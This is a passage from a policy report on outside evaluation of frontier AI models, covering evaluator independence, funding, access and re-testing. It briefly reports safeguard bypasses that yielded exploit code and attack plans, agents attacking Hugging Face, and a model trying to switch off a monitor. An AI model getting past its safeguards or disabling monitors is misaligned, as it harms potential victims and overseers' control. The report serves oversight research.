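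Developers' teams would look for planted flaws in their own company's models and in rivals' models, using the same methods for both. This is feasible, since Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models in 2025. If developers found flaws in rivals' models but missed similar ones in their own, a conflict of interest would be the likely cause. If outside evaluators missed flaws only when they had ordinary accounts, the cause would be limited access. The organisers could also vary who chose and paid the outside evaluators, as researchers did with pollution auditors in India.

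Officials would then read only each team's summary and decide whether to allow the model's release. The organisers could compare these decisions with the right answers, and with the decisions of officials who had the full records and technical help. This would measure how much dependence on others' evaluations worsens officials' decisions, including when an evaluation is accurate but leaves an official with the wrong impression.

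Teams that know they are taking part in the experiment may work more carefully than usual, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. The experiment would detect a large difference between the groups but might miss one as small as the gap in drug trials. Governments could begin more cheaply by asking a developer, an outside evaluator and their own institute to answer the same question about the same version of a model, and publishing all three answers with the scoring rules.

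## Which evaluations influence debate and decisions

An accurate evaluation protects nobody if the people who could act on it ignore it. Evaluations can influence a government by drawing its attention to a risk, by supplying the figures people use to discuss that risk, or by determining what officials decide. One kind of influence can occur without another. For example, an oversight body might make every decision itself, but only on subjects for which someone had sent it test results. There is good evidence that outside evaluations supply the figures used in debate, some evidence that they affect which risks governments consider, and very little that they determine decisions.

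### Responses to outside findings

In the Belfer Center study of November 2026, Casper and colleagues looked for public signs that outside evaluations had led to action. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about the most advanced models.

They classified 211 of these findings as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. The researchers also set criteria in advance for significant risk, and 179 findings met them. They counted a company's response only if it publicly described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly linked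 that measure to the finding. The measure also had to be proportionate to the risk. Only 25 of the 179 findings (14%) received such a response.

The researchers used developers' own frameworks to define hazards, so companies cannot easily object that the findings concern risks the industry does not recognise. But the study therefore provides little evidence about discrimination or job losses, which those frameworks mostly leave out.

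Requiring a public link to the finding is a demanding test. If an institute finds a way past a model's protections and the developer fixes the weakness the next day, the study counts the fix as a response if the developer announces it and credits the institute, but not if the developer quietly includes it in its next update. A company may keep quiet for security reasons, or may have replaced the model before the report came out. Companies also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. The study begins with published reports, so it leaves out warnings that evaluators give developers privately before a release, which may be the ones that companies act on most.

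The 86% is therefore the share of dangerous findings for which an outsider could not tell from the public record whether the company had dealt with the problem, not the share that companies ignored. An oversight body without access to the company is in the same position, so it may depend on the developer to learn whether a known weakness still exists.

Casper and colleagues found records of policymakers using 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, and of binding action in one case. These figures may understate the influence of research, because a law can draw on years of research without citing any particular finding. Governments also had few powers to act on the findings. The AI Office, for example, could enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models only from August 2026, the last month the study covered. The low figure for binding action is good evidence that findings rarely led to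 orders, but officials with stronger powers might have acted on more of them.

### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the US government made a binding decision about particular models, and it had its own testing office to consult. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

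On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The test that prompted the decision was done by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and not by CAISI. They found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays a report by Politico, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about this on 11 June, after officials had asked Amazon for feedback. He contacted the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, as Axios' *Inside the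 White House's AI power center* (2026) points out. Officials spent much of the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told them in a series of calls that they had misunderstood the problem.

Officials also had reasons that did not come from any test. *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, reports that they had been considering sanctions for weeks. They had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos, but later learned that about 50 more had received access, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld any partner's name. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026)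 reports that a senior official instead blamed Anthropic's reaction to the concerns about Fable.

CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. But Transformer concludes that CAISI was only peripherally involved and that its evaluations seem to have had little influence. It attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, after the government had acted.

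CAISI may have played a larger part in reopening access. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes him as writing that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". Four days later he lifted the controls on both Fable and Mythos. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity.

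By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, it says, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments that month, so the public has only the developer's account of what the government's testers found. Anthropic does not say when CAISI tested the old safeguards, so its account does not show that the government had imposed the controls against its own testers' advice. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles also pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI's tests may have given officials a technical reason for what they already wanted to do.

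A quick government test could have been useful before the decision to switch off Fable. Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tried, including a small one of its own and models from two other companies, could write the same demonstration code as Fable. If that is correct, switching off Fable did not take this ability away from attackers. CAISI could have checked much of the comparison using models that were already available.

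Most of the public record is second-hand and comes from people with an interest in the outcome, as Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* a few days after the order. Still, the case is good evidence that a government can leave its own capable testers out of a major decision. Amazon's finding had more influence than CAISI's, probably because a chief executive took it directly to a cabinet member. Defenders of the decision can reply that tests could not have settled it, because a test can measure how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards but not whether the developer knows who its customers are.

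The government has since brought its testers closer to the White House. It has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the center has no permanent head. Two former officials said that staff had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Some observers think this could make the center more prominent, while critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings. Both could happen, and the tests would then influence officials more and public debate less.

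### How METR's time horizon became a common figure

Outside evaluators have had more success in supplying the figures people use to discuss AI. METR introduced its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, in a March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR calculated that, if the results carried over to real software work, within five years AI could do many tasks that take a person a month.

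Within weeks, *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, used METR's trend to help estimate when AI would match the best programmers. In August OpenAI included METR's estimate for GPT-5, a little over two hours, in the model's system card. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned, and the UN Panel both used METR's work to describe progress in programming.

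People without technical training can easily understand a task that takes a programmer two hours, whereas a score of 70% on a test means little to anyone who has not seen the questions. With this measure, readers can also plot models from different years on one line and extend it into the future. METR keeps the measure up to date and lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, though not all of them use it.

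It also has few alternatives, partly because it is expensive to produce. METR has to pay skilled people to attempt the tasks, and it needs longer tasks as models improve. Esposito and Zhang assume in their model that the cost of a useful test question rises faster and faster with its difficulty. Most oversight bodies could not afford to build their own version, so they quote METR's.

METR needs developers' help to keep the measure current. It carried out 12 of the 15 evaluations in partnership with the developers, and the other three were of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. If the leading American companies stopped co-operating, METR could still test their released models, though it would learn less about how the models behave inside those companies.

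Several of METR's qualifications tend to disappear when others repeat its figures:

- The usual figure describes tasks that a model fails half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, requiring success 80% of the time cut the horizon to about 15 minutes.
- The horizon measures how long the task takes a person. METR has warned that it is not the length of time for which a model can work alone.
- The tasks are tidier than most jobs, and a computer can mark most of the answers. In a later METR study of 18 real programming tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was good enough to use without changes.
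- The estimates are imprecise. METR's range for GPT-5 ran from about one hour to more than four, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

METR's results do not support the conclusion that a company could give a model a morning's worth of a programmer's work and expect it to be done. An official who reads only that AI can do "two-hour tasks" might reasonably reach that conclusion.

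Government testers can partly check METR's findings. Like METR, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models' autonomy by how long tasks take people. It reports that models' success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. This supports METR's finding that models improved quickly, but does not confirm how often the time horizon doubles.

METR's measure is strong evidence that one small organisation can supply a figure that governments, companies and forecasters all use. There is less evidence that it changed what any of them did. The people who quote it might have reached similar conclusions from other tests or from using the models.

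### Which risks get evaluated

Outside testers who examine models before release mostly study weapons, hacking and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what outsiders tested for one developer. SecureBio studied biological risks and Pattern Labs studied hacking. METR looked at whether the model could automate AI research, copy itself or sabotage work, while Apollo Research looked for deception. CAISI and UK AISI tested chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, and two other organisations tried to bypass the safeguards. None of the eight was assigned to test for discrimination or effects on employment.

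Other subjects get less attention, although academics study some of them widely. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts*, Anka Reuel and colleagues compared developers' reports at a model's release with evaluations published later. They found that developers' reporting on social effects was sparse and often superficial, and that reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Academics and nonprofits covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But only developers could reliably report some facts, such as the source of their training data and the working conditions of their content moderators.

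Effects on employment are harder to evaluate in this way. They depend on what employers do with a model, so economists need payroll records and surveys as well as tests. Kalkar and colleagues note that most evaluations have focused on the capabilities of text models and neglected how people interact with AI and its effects on wider systems. Such effects are best studied where people use the product, but the organisations that use it rarely have the information they need from the developer.

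The shortage of tests in languages other than English has more to do with resources. Adan and colleagues cite an estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power, and research showing that speakers of poorly served languages pay more for the same amount of useful output. They also report Reuel and colleagues' finding that people and organisations from poorer countries are underrepresented among evaluators.

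### Suppliers' interests or severity

One explanation for the overall pattern is that developers choose what is evaluated. Kalkar and colleagues argue that because companies hold the data, logs and models, they largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work and what the public sees. A developer can present a strong result on hacking as a sign of technical progress as well as danger, but a finding that its model rejects qualified job applicants because of their race brings it only complaints and lawsuits.

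Esposito and Zhang use an economic model to make a version of this argument. They assume that whoever produces a test receives only a fraction, α, of its value to society, and so spends too little on improving it. If an improvement is worth $10 million to the public and α is 0.2, the producer will spend at most $2 million on it. Esposito and Zhang apply this to benchmarks in general, but the fraction probably varies by subject. A company that measures its model's hacking skills can use the results to sell the model to security teams, whereas most of the benefit of a test for hiring discrimination goes to job applicants, who do not pay for it.

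Reuel and colleagues found some direct evidence for this explanation in interviews. Developers said they often gave social effects low priority unless reporting on them would help sell the product or satisfy a regulator.

The other explanation is the severity of the harm. A biological weapon could kill millions of people, while most discriminatory decisions harm fewer people at a time and leave victims some chance of redress. An institute that can study only a few subjects may sensibly start with the worst outcomes. UK AISI has no product to sell, yet the main results in its trends report also concern chemistry and biology, hacking, and autonomy. Severity could also explain why developers report less on bias than they used to, since newer models pose dangers that older ones did not.

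Severity is a better explanation for the focus on biological weapons than for the lack of attention to other subjects. A government could consider a pandemic the worst danger and still want to know whether a model used by millions of people treats them fairly. Both explanations can be true, because developers and security officials often want the same tests.

Funders may also affect which evaluations influence debate and decisions. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that funding for the outside evaluations cited in system cards comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would explain. A few foundations worried about catastrophe could produce much of this concentration without any influence from developers.

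### Whether evaluations set the agenda

Governments pay for evaluations of risks that already worry them, so a large number of evaluations of a risk does not prove that they put it on the agenda. For example, in spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators asked two of them for help with a bombing and two for help with an attack on the electricity grid. They got past the safeguards on each and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO concluded that the resulting plans were largely viable, although its investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience. It acknowledged that it had run too few trials to compare the products.

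Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested GAO's investigation, called for legislation when the report became public in November. She said one of the first hearings of the Senate committee she is about to chair would cover AI risks to homeland security. GAO's tests gave her new evidence on a subject she had already chosen, much as lobbyists' help lets legislators do more on issues they already care about. The case also shows that a public body can get politicians' attention with tests that do not depend on developers' co-operation.

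Legislators sometimes act on risks that evaluators have largely neglected. California passed its first law on companion chatbots in October 2025, after parents sued AI companies over their children's suicides. The lawsuits and the press coverage of them probably did more to get the law passed than any test of a model.

Specialist institutes may be easier to steer than legislatures, because what they can study depends on which tests and models they can get. But nobody appears to have compared what an institute studied before and after a supplier began offering it tests, so the gaps in coverage could exist because suppliers set the agenda or because suppliers and governments fear the same disasters.

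## Which safeguards keep supplied evaluations reliable

An oversight body that cannot repeat the evaluations it receives can still insist on rules about who selects the evaluator, who pays, what the evaluator may see, who decides what to publish, and whether anyone repeats a sample of the tests. Other industries have tried most of these rules, and researchers in India tested several of them together in a large experiment.

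### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. The factories used to choose and pay the auditors themselves. In 2009 Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues began working with the state's pollution regulator on a different arrangement, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose about half of 473 factories to follow new rules for two years, while the rest carried on as before.

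Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. Each auditor received a fixed fee, paid from a central pool and high enough to cover the cost of proper measurement. Staff from engineering colleges then visited a random sample of the factories and repeated some of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

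Auditors under the old rules reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules and were more honest under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

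Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much the factories' emissions vary). The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, and they had good reason to, because the regulator could close factories and mostly used this power against the worst offenders. An honest audit might have much less effect when the body that receives it can only give advice.

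Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so their results do not show how much random assignment, central payment and re-testing each contributed. For AI, central payment would be the easiest to copy, since a fund can pay evaluators even if there are only a few. Re-testing would also work if a second team could get access to the same version of the model.

Random assignment would be harder in AI because evaluators are few and specialised. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed evaluators, told NPR that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. If only two can test a model's knowledge of virology, the developer knows it will get one or the other, and each evaluator knows it will soon be assigned the same developer again. A regulator could still stop the developer from choosing the more lenient of the two.

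The bonus for accuracy would only partly carry over to AI evaluation. An auditor who measures smoke has a standard instrument and a legal limit, but two competent AI evaluators can honestly reach different results. Even METR alone got different results when it scored the same attempts in three ways. A fund could pay a bonus for matching a re-test when the test has fixed questions and marking rules. In open-ended searches, the bonus might penalise an evaluator for finding something the second team missed.

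### Credit ratings before and after 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the 1970s the large agencies began charging the bond issuers instead. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) studies the effect of this change. Moody's started charging corporate bond issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. In between, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. Once it also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated among bonds that were expected to bring in higher fees or came from weaker borrowers. This suggests that the agency's income influenced its judgement.

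Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks also chose their rating agency. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could take its business to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

The US Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, to examine every registered rating agency each year. The act also made agencies publish more about their methods and exposed them to more lawsuits. The Senate had voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a public board would have assigned agencies to rate complex securities. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC did not adopt it. Borrowers still choose and pay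 the agencies that rate their debt, and three agencies still issue more than 90% of ratings.

One of the new liability rules failed almost immediately. It would have made rating agencies liable as experts if their ratings appeared in the sales documents for certain securities. The agencies refused to let issuers print their ratings. Other rules required the documents to include those ratings, so the refusal threatened to stop sales. Within days the SEC said it would let issuers leave the ratings out. A government that licenses only a handful of AI evaluators could face the same refusal if it made them liable for mistakes.

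The wider Dodd-Frank reforms also had mixed results. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that after the law passed, agencies gave lower ratings and issued more warnings about companies that did not go on to default. Investors also learned less from their downgrades. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by becoming more pessimistic rather than more accurate. AI evaluators under a similar threat might call every model potentially dangerous, which would do little to help an official decide which one to stop.

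Gujarat changed who selected and paid the auditors, and false reports fell sharply. After 2008, the United States added supervision and penalties but mostly left selection and payment unchanged, and it achieved much less. The two industries differ in many other ways, but the comparison favours ending developers' control over who evaluates them. Most current proposals for licensing AI evaluators would not do this. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them.

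### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the law require developers to pay into a fund. A fund administrator would collect the money, then choose and pay an evaluator for each job. The administrator would be part of the body that licenses evaluators but have its own governance, and neither developers nor evaluators would have a say in running it.

Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting an evaluation plan. A committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules would first reject bids that fell short on method, security, expertise or staffing, then compare the prices of the rest. If several evaluators qualified, the committee would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. A developer could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement.

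The fund would pay evaluators as they reached agreed stages, such as finishing data collection or handing over evidence that others could inspect. An evaluator would earn the same whether the model did well or badly. The administrator would not see the findings, so the results could not affect its next choice of evaluator. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

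Other fields have used parts of this design for decades. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers, and has separate committees to commission research and review it. In the late 1990s, industry disputed two influential studies linking fine particles to early deaths, and outsiders could not check them because the health records were confidential. The institute commissioned Daniel Krewski and colleagues to reanalyse the records, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the original findings. AI evaluations often involve evidence that outsiders cannot see, so a jointly funded body could be useful in similar disputes.

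A voluntary fund would be much weaker. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. An irrevocable trust holds the board's money, but the board could not continue for long if Meta stopped adding to it. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic also thinks money for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources. For now, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate its models.

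Even a compulsory fund might depend on very few companies, which could lobby together for lower fees. Paying in stages could also discourage evaluators from pursuing unexpected findings, because they would have to justify departing from their plan. Kalkar and colleagues allow documented changes to the plan, and a fund could set aside some money in each contract for unexpected leads.

As with licensing, a small body would still need people who understand evaluations, because a committee that cannot tell a demanding test from an easy one will tend to choose the best-written plan.

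A body with legal powers but little money could copy an arrangement from British financial regulation. The Financial Conduct Authority can require a review of a bank or insurer by a "skilled person", and the firm pays. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer. An AI regulator that always appointed the reviewer itself could commission an occasional second opinion without paying for it or setting up a permanent fund.

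### Making insurers bear the risk

AI Frontiers proposes correcting the incentives in a different way, by requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that accepts a flattering safety report may later have to pay for the resulting harm out of its own capital, so it has a reason to hire strict evaluators and charge careless developers more. A verifier paid by the developer has much less to lose from a flattering report.

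Insurers have improved safety in this way before. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866 when boiler explosions were common, inspected the boilers it insured because it lost money when one exploded. It could learn what made a boiler dangerous from the many boilers it insured and the many accidents that occurred.

Insurers have no comparable record of AI disasters from which to calculate a premium. Their losses also stop at the policy limit. An insurer providing €1 billion of cover loses the same amount whether an accident causes €1 billion or €100 billion of damage, so it has no financial reason to prevent the additional damage. The US nuclear industry has had this problem since the 1950s. Federal law requires reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, but caps their total liability for an accident at roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide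 who pays for any damage above that.

Insurance also covers only harm for which a victim can win compensation. If a chatbot gradually makes millions of people slightly worse informed, nobody is likely to file a claim. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

Mandatory insurance would probably work best for frequent, moderate harms, such as security breaches by AI agents, where insurers can learn from claims. Insurers would still need evaluators with access to the models, and would recruit them from the same small pool as everyone else. The oversight body would have to decide how much cover to require and check that policies did not exclude the most serious risks.

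### What embedded evaluators may see

An honest, well-paid evaluator can still miss a danger if the developer does not show it the relevant records. Embedded assessments, in which evaluators have employee-like access and usually work in the developer's offices, should reduce this risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that governments already place inspectors inside nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses.

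METR's review of Anthropic's agent monitoring in March 2026 was the first embedded assessment at a leading AI developer. One METR employee spent three weeks there trying to get past some of the monitoring systems. METR chose a narrow subject for this pilot and did not examine the company's safety practices as a whole.

The second was an investigation of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Two METR employees worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had far more material than three people could read, so they gave much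 of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

The investigators still saw more than any regulator had, but neither they nor an official reading their report can tell what the missing data might have added. *Embedded Assessments* therefore recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, plus anything else they request unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. It also recommends running assessments continuously so that their findings stay current.

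More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions for a credible embedded evaluation:

- Evaluators are independent. Developers do not own or govern them or give them other significant business, and no payment depends on what they find.
- Developers admit several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
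- Evaluators can describe their methods, findings and access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and for reasons such as security or privacy.
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

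Many of the signatories work for evaluators, which would benefit from these conditions. But the conditions are specific enough for an oversight body to check, even one without engineers. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture appears to fail the first. NPR reports that Accenture also helps sell Anthropic's tools to other businesses, so a harsh evaluation could harm a relationship worth more to Accenture than the evaluation work. Accenture's staff may still do careful work, but an official would have to take that on trust.

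Access can also fail during an evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues suggest an arbitration authority to issue binding rulings when an evaluator and a developer disagree about what the evaluator needs. They also suggest letting evaluators report, as a valid finding, that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A developer could then no longer get a favourable report by withholding damaging records. Even a very small regulator could adopt this rule, as long as the law let it delay a release because an evaluation was inconclusive.

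### The dismissals at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators employee-like access in September 2026. The next month, OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had broken company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and worried that OpenAI might search their phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors.

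Both sides could be describing the same events. An employee who tells an evaluator something useful without permission may break a confidentiality rule, and the company may regard this as a serious breach even if the evaluator needed the information. OpenAI has not published the evidence outsiders would need to judge whether the dismissals were justified.

Whichever account is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. The Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation, but not the staff who talk to them. An oversight body that relies on embedded assessments would have reason to ask for legal protection for employees who answer an evaluator's questions in good faith.

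### What OpenAI and its assessors agreed

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The organisations will mostly study alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend, and the systems meant to catch models that do not.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; OpenAI approves which employees they may interview |
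| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets priorities within that run; the scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for 2027; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

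Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to others, that there were no standards yet for such assessments, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

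thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the question that a regulator most needs an embedded evaluator to answer, because the other evidence comes almost entirely from the company. All three dismissed researchers also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

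OpenAI's agreements give outsiders more access than they normally have. Apollo will see training data, records of changes to training, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI has also agreed that Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". An official can at least learn which questions Apollo could not investigate. But the agreements are voluntary, and OpenAI could decline to renew any of them.

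### Who decides what is published

Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation, for example that a model once tried to switch off a monitor, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

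Requiring the company's confirmation protects it from rumours and from employees' honest mistakes. It also lets the company keep a damaging fact out of a report if the only evidence is in records that the evaluator cannot see. Publishing the company's refusal to confirm would help readers only if Apollo could also give some idea of the subject.

Developers also want time to fix problems before an evaluator describes them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this is among the seven principles OpenAI published for assessors in September. The request is reasonable where a description would help an attacker. Security researchers commonly give companies a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix a fault, then publish even if it remains unfixed. Without a deadline, a developer could delay an embarrassing report until it had replaced the model.

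*Embedded Assessments* proposes that evaluators report in detail at least every quarter, control the text of their reports, and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. As a further safeguard, a regulator could require the unredacted report, as California's proposed rules would.

Evaluators sometimes publish unwelcome conclusions under the present voluntary terms. Anthropic gave METR non-public material to review part of a risk report, which argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR did not find that the risk was high. A small office would struggle to make this kind of judgement unaided. The review is also evidence that a developer may tolerate public criticism from an evaluator it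 has given access, though one example cannot show how often this happens.

Another rule is to make researchers record their plans before they start. A researcher who has named one outcome in advance cannot later choose whichever of ten outcomes looks best. Medicine offers some evidence for this rule. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) examined large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Researchers began to register their main outcome in advance in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later. Treatments may also have become harder to improve, so registration may not explain the whole change.

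The evaluation plans that Kalkar and colleagues want could do the same for AI if evaluators had to file them with the regulator. An official with no technical training can compare a plan with the final report and ask why a planned test is missing.

### When re-testing makes honesty pay

Re-testing means repeating a sample of submitted evaluations to check that they were run and reported truthfully. The possibility of a check can improve even work that nobody checks. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) provides evidence of this by comparing foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some countries let the US accounting oversight board inspect their auditors and others did not. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business.

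A regulator can estimate how much re-testing it needs from four numbers: the share of evaluations it re-tests (p), the chance that a re-test exposes a false report (d), the fine (F) and the company's gain from misreporting (G). Honest reporting pays when

p × d × F > G.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer could gain €10 million by hiding a bad result, perhaps because it avoids a short delay to a release. The regulator re-tests one evaluation in ten, and a re-test exposes a false report half the time. The developer then has a 5% chance of being caught, so the fine must exceed €10 million ÷ 0.05, or €200 million, to deter it.

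The AI Act caps fines at 3% of yearly turnover. In this example, a maximum fine of €600 million is more than enough to deter a company with a turnover of €20 billion, but €150 million is too little to deter one with a turnover of €5 billion. To deter the smaller company, the regulator would have to re-test more than 13% of evaluations or catch more than two-thirds of the false reports it re-tests.

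Above all, the calculation assumes that the regulator imposes the maximum fine in every case it detects. It also assumes that the company knows the odds, cares only about the average outcome and loses nothing else if caught. Damage to its reputation would make honesty more attractive, but smaller fines would make it less attractive, and regulators rarely impose the maximum. In 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta a record €1.2 billion under EU privacy law, about 1% of the company's turnover, when the law allows up to 4%. If the Commission likewise imposed a quarter of the maximum, even the larger AI company would face a fine of only €150 million.

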